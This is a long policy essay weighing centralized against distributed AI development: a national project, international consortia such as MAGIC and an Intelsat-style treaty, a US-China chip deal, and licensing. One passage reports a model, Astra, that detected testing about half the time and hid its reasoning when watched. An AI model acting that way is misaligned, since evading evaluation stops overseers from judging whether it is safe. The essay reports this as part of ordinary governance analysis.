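The original Manhattan Project gives some support to this worry, because it did not slow down when the initial reason for hurrying had gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Almost everyone else carried on, and America dropped atomic bombs on Japan the following August. The country was still at war, so this is not a close parallel to a peacetime project.

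Companies have not done much better. Rodriguez recounts how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The pause was expensive, and it shows that a company can stop voluntarily. But safety testers then found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe.

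Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. A national project would have an advantage here because it would not depend on sales. But its leaders would answer to a president and generals, who might or might not be more patient, depending on how much they feared China.

### Keeping the secrets

The strongest argument for a single project is protection against theft, which can erase a lead overnight. Davidson and Hadshar accept that, other things being equal, one project would be more secure because it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on security, and help from the government's own specialists.

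A single project might not be easier to secure than several companies. It would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it harder and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. The government could also protect several companies, or require strict security from all of them, and they would have strong commercial reasons to comply. Some weaknesses grow with size, because every additional employee or building gives spies another way in, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones put together.

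Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging American AI projects is more likely to keep dangerous models from less capable thieves than from China. Better security would stop many criminals and smaller states. But China has some of the world's most capable spies, and a single American project would give them even more reason to try. A merger might therefore do much to stop dangerous AI from spreading but very little to protect the American lead.

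The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a national project would not end the race. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. During those years the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while America kept its bombs. Even a real monopoly did not make a determined rival agree to limits, although superintelligence might give its owner far more leverage than a handful of atomic bombs did. Stolen AI might also be more useful than stolen blueprints. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, whereas anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model the same day.

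Davidson and Hadshar say they are not security experts, and the first reason they list for doubting their own conclusion is that a centralized project might be the only kind that is secure enough. Anyone who believes private companies can never keep out Chinese intelligence has good reason to disagree with them.

### Could the project be designed to share power?

A government could try to set limits on a single project from the start. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, so that the public gets good access. The government could require the project to publish what its systems can do and how risky they are. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media.

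But the government could drop these measures. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers, while a monopoly that shares its models does so only because of a policy. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to be much closer to the government than several companies would be, because one president cannot pay equal attention to everyone. They have found no convincing plan for stopping a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks and balances.

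That gap is a major reason for their tentative verdict against a merger, though they warn against being very confident in centralizing. But their alternative also needs a competent government. Regulating several AI companies well is difficult, and a government that could do so might also be able to run one project well, so comparing a badly run national project with well-regulated companies would be unfair. They also acknowledge that a merger may be inevitable, in which case its design matters more than whether it is a good idea.

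### Would rivals sabotage it?

Buterin does not want a government to back a single approved company, partly because such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy" (quoted in CryptoPotato). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what those enemies might do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

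Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and they may die along with everyone else if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project first. Frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and staff whom foreign agents can bribe or blackmail. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, and bomb the site if nothing else worked. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They criticize proposals for an AI Manhattan Project for assuming that China would do nothing while America gained permanent superiority.

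States have sabotaged one another's technology before, with mixed results. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret weapons programme. Attacking an American data centre would be far riskier for China, because America, unlike Iran and Iraq at the time, has nuclear weapons. China might therefore limit itself to methods it could deny, which might only cause delays.

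The argument supports Buterin's position by giving a concrete reason why a bid for dominance could make the world less stable. But it applies to any clear leader, including a private company, and would still apply if America kept several developers. It also conflicts with d/acc's goal of much stronger computer security everywhere, because mutual sabotage can deter a country only while its AI projects are easy to see and easy to damage. If that security were achieved, China would find it harder to stop an American project by hacking and might have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

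### Plan C and the problem of several good guys

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, does not want a national race. His first choice, Plan A, is an agreement between America and China. The blog's *Introducing Plan A* explains that both countries would know where every AI chip is and could inspect the data centres that use them. Plan C, for use if the two countries never agree, resembles Aschenbrenner's plan with laboratories in place of the government.

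In Buterin's account, the safety-minded laboratories race until just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. If more than one of them is in front at that point, they agree with each other to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe until their rivals have almost caught up.

How well this works depends on how hard alignment is. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander hopes that imperfect safety techniques will hold up long enough for AI systems to take over the research and find better ones. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a very good version of the plan would work more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz is unsure, but he sees several ways the chance of catastrophe could exceed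 90 percent. The techniques may not work, the laboratories may apply them badly, or people may solve alignment and still have no good plan for what to do with the resulting AIs.

Buterin's objection is partly moral, and he bases it on Alexander's writing. In the 2010s Alexander argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C is the second kind of method. A reckless company that believes it is responsible can use the same reasoning to justify racing.

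Buterin also has a practical objection, according to EconoTimes. He argues that if several laboratories each adopted Plan C, each would start to see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. They would become more secretive and trust fewer and fewer people. He adds that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth from AI focus on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim.

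Laboratories founded over concerns about who controls AGI or how safely it is built have already each added a competitor to the race, though their founders may all have been sincere. OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly because its founders feared that Google would control AGI. People who left OpenAI over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the stated aim of building only a safe superintelligence. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that it raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion.

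These cases do not prove that Plan C must fail. Google and the Chinese companies would have been building advanced AI anyway, and a few laboratories whose leaders all fear human extinction might find it easier to pause together than companies whose leaders do not. But the plan depends on that pause, and the laboratories would have to agree to it after years of racing one another, when they had the most to gain from winning.

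They would also have to judge the last possible moment correctly, and their rivals would probably be hiding their progress. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a worst case in which someone discovers a sudden improvement, perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and uses it to find all the other improvements first. A laboratory could then run out of time six months earlier than it expected.

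### Is it only a fallback?

Alexander's defence is that people can work for Plan A while preparing for its likely failure. According to Mowshowitz, he expects a large share of the futures in which humanity survives to come from Plan C. Buterin's comparison with openly nationalist racing is partly unfair, because most nationalists are not asking for a treaty that would make the race unnecessary.

However, Plan C cannot be held in reserve until negotiations fail. The laboratories would need their lead by then, so they have to race now, and Buterin accordingly describes the racing as happening now. Racing could make a pause less likely by using up the time for negotiation and convincing China that America is not serious. It could also make a pause more likely, since Alexander argues for Plan A on the grounds that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But the larger America's lead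 becomes, the less reason America has to accept a tie.

Alexander attacks the alternative, SURA, which is the call to stop even if others carry on. By his definition, employees should resign even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors. He fears that this would leave the race to the people who care least.

A simple formula shows why the two sides disagree. If *p* is the chance of a global pause, *a* is the chance of surviving with a pause and *c* is the chance of surviving under Plan C, the overall chance of survival is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent and *a* is 95 percent, and that a wave of resignations would raise *p* to 30 percent but lower *c* by five percentage points. Someone who starts with *c* at 75 percent should oppose the resignations, because they reduce the overall chance of survival from 79 to 77.5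 percent. Someone who starts with *c* at 20 percent should support them, because they raise it from 35 to 39 percent. Much of the disagreement about SURA therefore comes down to how hard people think it is to align AI.

Mowshowitz also questions whether resignations would harm Plan C. He grants that it would suffer if every careful person left, but thinks a modest number of public departures could help both plans. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an example. According to Singh, Coxon told WIRED that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity" and called for more coordination between companies and governments. His warning made headlines, but it is hard to tell whether it brought a pause closer.

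Stopping need not be permanent either. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. He proposes that one leading laboratory stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment research and products. The laboratory would define the pause to suit itself, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everybody else, and would invite other companies and governments to join and improve the terms. If nobody joined, it would resume training.

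Alexander might reply that the laboratory should instead promise to pause once its rivals do, since it would lose nothing in the meantime. Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange. A company that made such a promise would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A laboratory that pauses first can at least begin without knowing whether its rivals have stopped.

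Under Irving's version, a laboratory would lose part of its lead, perhaps a few months, and would test the assumption behind both Plan C and the national project that nobody else will ever stop. The American government could try the same thing with China, but it would have much more trouble knowing whether China had followed, because neither country can yet see what the other is training. Plan A's inspections would solve that problem if the two governments could agree to admit each other's inspectors.

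## Could a single international laboratory be governed safely?

A laboratory owned by several countries might avoid the worst features of a national project. Rivals with a share in it would have less reason to sabotage it, and no single president would command it. The member states could also end the race by stopping everyone else from competing. Whether supporters of d/acc could accept such a laboratory depends on who would control it once it succeeded.

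### MAGIC

The purest version of a single international laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in October 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced development, jointly fund the laboratory, guard it closely and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside how to get countries to agree to the ban and how to enforce it.

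In his essay a month later, Buterin wrote that if MAGIC succeeded in creating superintelligence, it would have "a natural path to becoming a de-facto minimal world government". He did not spell out the path, but there are two obvious ones. First, enforcing the ban everywhere, including in countries that never joined, would require the power to find and shut down a secret data centre on any country's territory. Second, the laboratory would own the only superintelligence. Its member governments would formally be in charge, but they would soon depend on its advice about everything, including how to supervise it.

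Some people who favour an international project make the same forecast but draw the opposite conclusion from Buterin's. *AGI and World Government*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues that if some project is going to end up with that much power anyway, a coalition of democracies should run it, under openly temporary rules and with real benefits for the countries left out. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the world can avoid having such a project at all. Buterin hopes that it can, through delay and better defences. If he is wrong, rejecting MAGIC would leave the same power to whichever company or country gained it first.

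Buterin also objects, based on his polls, that people don't trust any specific governance mechanism with this much power. But the polls didn't describe how the monopolist would make decisions, so they can't show that people would reject every possible design.

People often call an international laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name is confusing because some proposals that cite CERN would not create a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), for example, is a plan for "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise depend on America or China for advanced AI. They would share the cost of pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and concentrate on promising research that doesn't require matching the leaders' scale. They would also try to make unusually reliable AI for industries that can't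 risk mistakes. The paper also cites Airbus, which is a better precedent because European countries created it to compete with American aircraft makers. Defensive accelerationists have little reason to fear such a laboratory as a monopolist, since it would increase the number of frontier developers, though it would also be one more competitor in the race.

### A constitution for a monopoly

The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a much more detailed design for a monopoly in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the details to be wrong, and offers them to give people something concrete to criticize.

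The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the world can't make advanced chips without their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes America would refuse. He concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any say.

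Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share of the project | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not spelled out |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

America could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, these decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to deploy a model or publish its weights, and amending the treaty. Members would also need a two-thirds vote to set limits on the AI's values, one of which should be that it is not loyal to any single country or person. If that limit worked, it would block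 AI-enabled coups that depend on secret loyalties.

The monopoly would be narrower than MAGIC's. Member countries would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), roughly 50 times what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. The project would also check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research, because AI that improves AI might produce a sudden leap. Smaller models would remain free of these controls. Forethought would even encourage some capabilities, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation, that could help people manage the danger.

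Countries that stayed outside the project but agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The offer is generous by the standards of great-power politics, but the countries receiving it could not enforce its terms.

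MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at the crucial moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. That would leave less time to build the defences that d/acc advocates want. As with a national project, nobody knows whether it would stop once ahead.

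### Who could change the rules?

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would demand protection from the others. He also points out that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. For illustration, if each of nine leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be less than one in a thousand.

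But that calculation is based on every leader having one vote. In MacAskill's design, the American president decides all ordinary matters, so for those the risk is still one in ten. The extra safety applies only to major decisions. Deploying a model is a major decision, but the project could use a model for its own research for months before deploying it to anyone. During that time, a few people would have exclusive access to the most capable AI in the world. Members could close this gap by treating important internal uses as deployment.

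The project could also change the 10<sup>27</sup> threshold as algorithms improved, and such changes are not on the list of major decisions. If America could lower the threshold with its own votes, it could bring more developers under the project's control without any other country's consent.

MacAskill's main proposal requires six founders to agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. America's 52 percent is well short of that if every share carries a vote. However, companies can't vote, and the project would sell the last 23 percent of shares in stages. If members counted only the shares that carry votes, then before any of those sales America would have 52 votes out of at most 77, or about 67.5 percent, which is enough to amend the treaty alone. The same would be true later if companies bought the whole 23 percent. The omission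 is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but it shows how easily one clause could give one country control of a project it shares with eight other investors.

### What if America walked out?

MacAskill worries that America might take over the data centres after creating AGI, and he proposes two physical safeguards. Only half of the computing power would be in America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that nobody could read them unless six agreed.

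He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. The project would choose a random curve, defined by an equation with six unknown numbers, whose height at zero is the secret key. Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the equation and so reveal the key. With only five points, every possible key fits equally well, so five founders who conspired would learn nothing about the key.

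Splitting the decryption key is a mathematically sound way to protect the model's weights while they are stored. To use the model, however, the project has to decrypt the weights inside working chips, which gives whoever physically controls the chips a chance to copy the weights. Special hardware can make copying harder, but few engineers would promise that it could withstand a government with months of undisturbed access. Splitting the key therefore protects the weights better against a thief than against the host country.

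If any one of the nine leaders could use the kill switches, a reckless or corrupt government could blackmail the other eight. If several had to agree, America might seize the buildings while they argued. MacAskill admits that America might not accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, but then America could leave and keep whatever chips remained.

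The departing Americans would also take knowledge with them. Under MacAskill's plan, the project hires one or more companies to do the work, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their engineers would still know how to build AGI if the chips were destroyed. The other founders could slow America's recovery by refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment. This is a serious threat because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines. But it would work slowly, and a country that had just taken control of superintelligence might need only weeks to get its way.

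### Where the satellite comparison breaks down

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent in some respects. The United States led the world in space technology in 1964 and could have built a satellite network alone. Instead, it joined with other countries under temporary rules that gave it about 61 percent of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969. These took effect in 1973 and capped any one member at 40 percent of the votes, so the United States peacefully gave up its majority within a decade.

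It did so because it still needed the other members. A satellite link between New York and Paris is useless if France won't connect to it. But a country that controlled superintelligence might no longer need its partners' money, scientists or markets. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the temporary rules would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. The other members could easily end up negotiating the permanent rules after America had AGI, when they had the least bargaining power. They would do better to settle the permanent rules first, even if that delayed the project.

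Intelsat's members shared all their technical information. A contributor to the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* points out that members of an AGI project might share only some of theirs, for instance by giving each founder an encrypted piece of the weights. Withholding information would help prevent theft, but it would leave the smaller members unable to check what the largest one was doing.

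The greatest difference between Intelsat and MacAskill's project is competition. Intelsat faced rival domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. Countries that disliked it eventually had alternatives. MacAskill's project would work only if it prevented such rivals from appearing. Intelsat's history therefore shows that countries can build an important technology together, but it provides little evidence about whether they could restrain a monopoly to which they had no alternative.

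MacAskill has become less sure that the world needs the international project he proposed. He now thinks it more likely than when he first wrote the proposal that AI research will speed up only moderately and that ordinary commercial pressure will solve alignment. He still prefers an international project to an American one, but he worries mainly that it would make bad decisions, be bureaucratic and concentrate power. For most people outside America, his design would be safer than a purely American project because a few other governments could veto the largest decisions. Someone who mainly fears a single controller would still have good reason to prefer several regulated companies.

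### Plan A: shared limits, many laboratories

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tells the story of a deal between America and China, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. The deal would not create a laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, calls it terrible for a monopoly or a small group of companies to control AI, whether chief executives or a president is in charge (interview for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

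The plan begins with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners think investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. The governments would move these chips into licensed data centres, where each could check what the other was doing. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

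Existing companies would keep training AI under a capability limit, which both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, the governments would stop raising the limit. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres. The planners chose this level because they believe people could contain such systems even if some were misaligned, but could not contain a superintelligence.

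Developers would have to publish their methods and the activity in their research clusters, although conversations with customers would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also make it harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty in its AI, because outsiders could examine how it chose the AI's values. It would also let companies in other countries catch up, which the planners want. In MacAskill's project, by contrast, secrecy is one of the benefits of a monopoly.

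Openness worries some people who fear extinction from AI. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that anyone could build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearances, much as they do with nuclear weapon designs. A member of the project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, either could run it in secret. The planners' main answer is to slow research into better algorithms and get most progress from additional chips, which inspectors can count. That should reduce the danger while the deal lasts, but it can't rule out a surprising discovery.

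### Is Plan A centralization?

Plan A lets multiple developers build AI but centralizes permission to do so. From d/acc's point of view, that makes it much safer than MAGIC. A government that can only forbid training runs can't use that power to design weapons or run a secret police force, whereas the owner of the only superintelligence could do both. The plan is also close to what Buterin asked for when he criticized export controls, because its limits would apply to both sides.

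Even so, control over permission is a lot of power. In the plan's imagined mid-2030s, AI does most of the work and only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, so anyone who could cut off a country's chips could ruin its economy. Kokotajlo says there would be no single global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others. But America and China would jointly control the supply of chips, and Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Those countries would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have to hope that the two superpowers kept their word.

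The plan includes a body called the Consortium, through which governments coordinate, but doesn't give it a constitution. This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the American president telephones Xi Jinping. They threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In the end, governments ban whatever a majority of nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

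The critic replies that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. He asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He also suspects that the planners left out a voting system because none exists that both countries would accept. Two members who disagree cannot form a majority, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists other things the two would dispute, including who sets the thresholds, who inspects buildings with military links and who keeps the technological lead.

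In response, a member of AI Futures Project said the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system. He thought public research and mutual checks would be a big improvement even if governments had to improvise a solution to each dispute. He is probably right that this is better than no agreement. The lack of a constitution also has an advantage for d/acc, since there is no central office to capture, but it means two leaders could change the rules informally.

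### Leaving the deal

Plan A deals better than MacAskill's design with the possibility that a leading country leaves. By then the United States and China would have far more chips, so a renewed race would be even faster than the one they stopped. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Each might hold kill switches for its rival's machines. They could also build in other countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

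If this worked, the country that broke the deal would gain little, and both countries would be back to roughly the computing power they started with. But they would still have years of published research, so the race might resume from a more dangerous point.

The threat to destroy everyone's chips could also go wrong. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that a country whose economy relied less on AI might gain from carrying it out, and so might do it for reasons unrelated to safety. Radar can detect a nuclear missile, so both sides know when the other has attacked, but experts might disagree about the evidence that an AI project is dangerous. That uncertainty makes it hard to know when to carry out the threat and lets a country easily use safety as an excuse.

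Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Could the two superpowers turn on everyone else?

MacAskill's proposal relies on its founders to restrain one another, and Plan A relies on America and China to do the same. This fails if they find they have more to gain by cooperating against their own citizens. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project plan argued that for any scheme that avoids concentrating power, there is a nearly identical one that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that the people in charge would always prefer the second. For example, China's government would have no obvious reason to insist on privacy for American users, nor would the American government for Chinese users.

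Privacy is a weakness in the plan. Its data centres would have equipment that lets inspectors see what the chips are doing. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander rejects the charge that this is a global panopticon and explains that tracking chips lets America and China make a deal without trusting each other. Knowing where a chip is reveals nothing about what people use it for, but critics worry more about governments reading what passes through the chips. Under the plan, at most 100,000 top-end chips, or their equivalent, could serve consumers with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations. Another 100 million could do so with a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If all three reached their limits, about 99.9 percent of the computing power would come without any promise of privacy.

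The planners would also ban new open-weight models at the frontier, so that people could not escape the monitoring by running an advanced AI at home. The member of the project replied that Plan A would still work "OK" without that ban and with much more private use. If he is right, the planners should drop the ban and allow much more private use, because those changes would remove much of d/acc's objection.

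He also argued that the surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they were doing. AI Futures Project maintains that a group of governments that includes some real democracies is far less bad than one global dictator. The critic doubts that the smaller democracies would have much influence, since China would object to a system in which they could outvote it. A deal between the United States and China would leave most of the world with little say, but two governments that distrust each other are harder for one person to take over than a single laboratory.

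### The handover

Plan A ends in a concentration of power, though the planners intend a benign one. Astral Codex Ten explains that in about 2040, once people are very certain that AIs are aligned, they would give the AIs final control over what the plan calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents would still set policy, but if one attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

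This would restore the check that Buterin fears losing when armies no longer need human soldiers. The planners want every earlier step to be reversible, but this one would be very hard to undo, because people who had misjudged an AI's values could hardly take the missiles back from it. It might also bring about the future Buterin described in 2023, in which humans live comfortably as something like pets.

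The planners would continue the pause until alignment was solved, with no deadline for handing over control. They calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But better technology would eventually let a university-scale computer train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every such machine without much more intrusive policing. Governments would then have to choose between closer surveillance, trusting the AIs, and relying on whatever defences people had built in the meantime.

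## Do licensing rules protect the public or entrench a few firms?

Plan A would license data centres under a treaty between two superpowers. A government can also license AI companies without a treaty, and people were already proposing this in 2023. Licensing is the mildest of the three ways to centralize AI, because private firms keep competing. It is also the closest to existing law.

### What makes a rule a licence

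A licensing regime applies to models above a threshold, usually set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer that wants to cross the threshold applies to an agency. The agency, or an outside laboratory it trusts, tests whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. If the agency refuses permission, the developer may not go ahead.

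A licensing agency can require permission before training, before release, or both. A licence that covers only release comes too late if the model is already dangerous inside the laboratory. But before training there is no model to test, so the agency has to judge the developer by its security, plans and record. That gives officials much more discretion and makes it harder for newcomers to get a licence.

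In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards and registration for the most capable models, and discussed licences as one way to enforce them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in their bipartisan framework that September. Congress passed none of these proposals. Dario Amodei also testified in 2023, and according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he recommended a "testing and auditing regime".

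Testing and auditing differ from licensing, though people often confuse them. A transparency law requires a developer to publish its safety plans and test results, an audit rule requires it to let outsiders check them, and a reporting rule requires it to tell officials about accidents. A developer that complies with all of these can still release its model, even if the results are alarming. Some proposals fall in between and give the government a veto, so a developer can release its model unless officials object. If the developer must also wait for officials to finish testing, a veto works much like a licence.

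### The circle of permitted developers

Buterin objects that licences shrink the group of people who may develop AI, that the public will distrust that group, and that it could become permanent. Licensed companies would have the money and expertise to influence the licensing agency, and a strong incentive to keep the rules that protect them.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. That record is a warning about licensing, but the board's job was to control routes, fares and competition. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies that aircraft are safe and has no duty to limit the number of manufacturers. An AI licence that depended only on a safety test would be more like the FAA's certification. That difference could disappear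 if officials came to believe, as many supporters of centralization do, that having fewer developers is itself safer.

The airlines' protection also ended. Congress opened the market in 1978, and new airlines entered it. An AI licensing regime could become permanent only if it gave the licensed firms, or the government behind them, enough power to prevent a similar reform. That is possible if the firms have superintelligence, but much less likely with today's AI.

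Many opponents of California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further for a new purpose). He thought that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, test their models and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued those that took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

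OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not expect it to protect them. Anthropic also opposed it at first but later, as the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts, told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

### The trouble with thresholds

Buterin's main criticism of SB 1047 was that it was too closely fitted to the technology of the day. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best available, and reported a training cost of about $6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so a newcomer with $6 million could not have built V3 from nothing.

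But SB 1047 would have left out those costs too, because it counted only the market price of the computing power used in training. DeepSeek's figure is therefore close to the one the bill would have used, and it is about one-eighteenth of the $100 million threshold. The omissions weaken the popular claim that anyone can now afford to build frontier AI, but they barely affect Buterin's objection.

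He also noted that costs were moving from training to use. OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before it answers, so a developer can get better results by spending more on each answer, which a threshold based on training costs doesn't cover.

One solution is to set the threshold by what a model can do. Anthropic's 2026 framework for regulating frontier AI starts with computing power and money but recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually switching to capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company expects dangerous models to need less and less computing power.

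A licensing rule that exempts small companies will miss a small company with a dangerous model. Extending the rule to every dangerous model would close that gap, but the rule would eventually apply to new companies that cannot easily afford the tests. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by paying for small developers' tests, but a developer whose model fails would still have to keep it off the market.

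### Do any current laws amount to a licence?

The main laws and proposals differ most in whether officials can stop a model.

| Rule | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and others the European Commission selects | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes, but developers need no approval before release |
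| California's SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety plans and test results, report incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Similar, with faster incident reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
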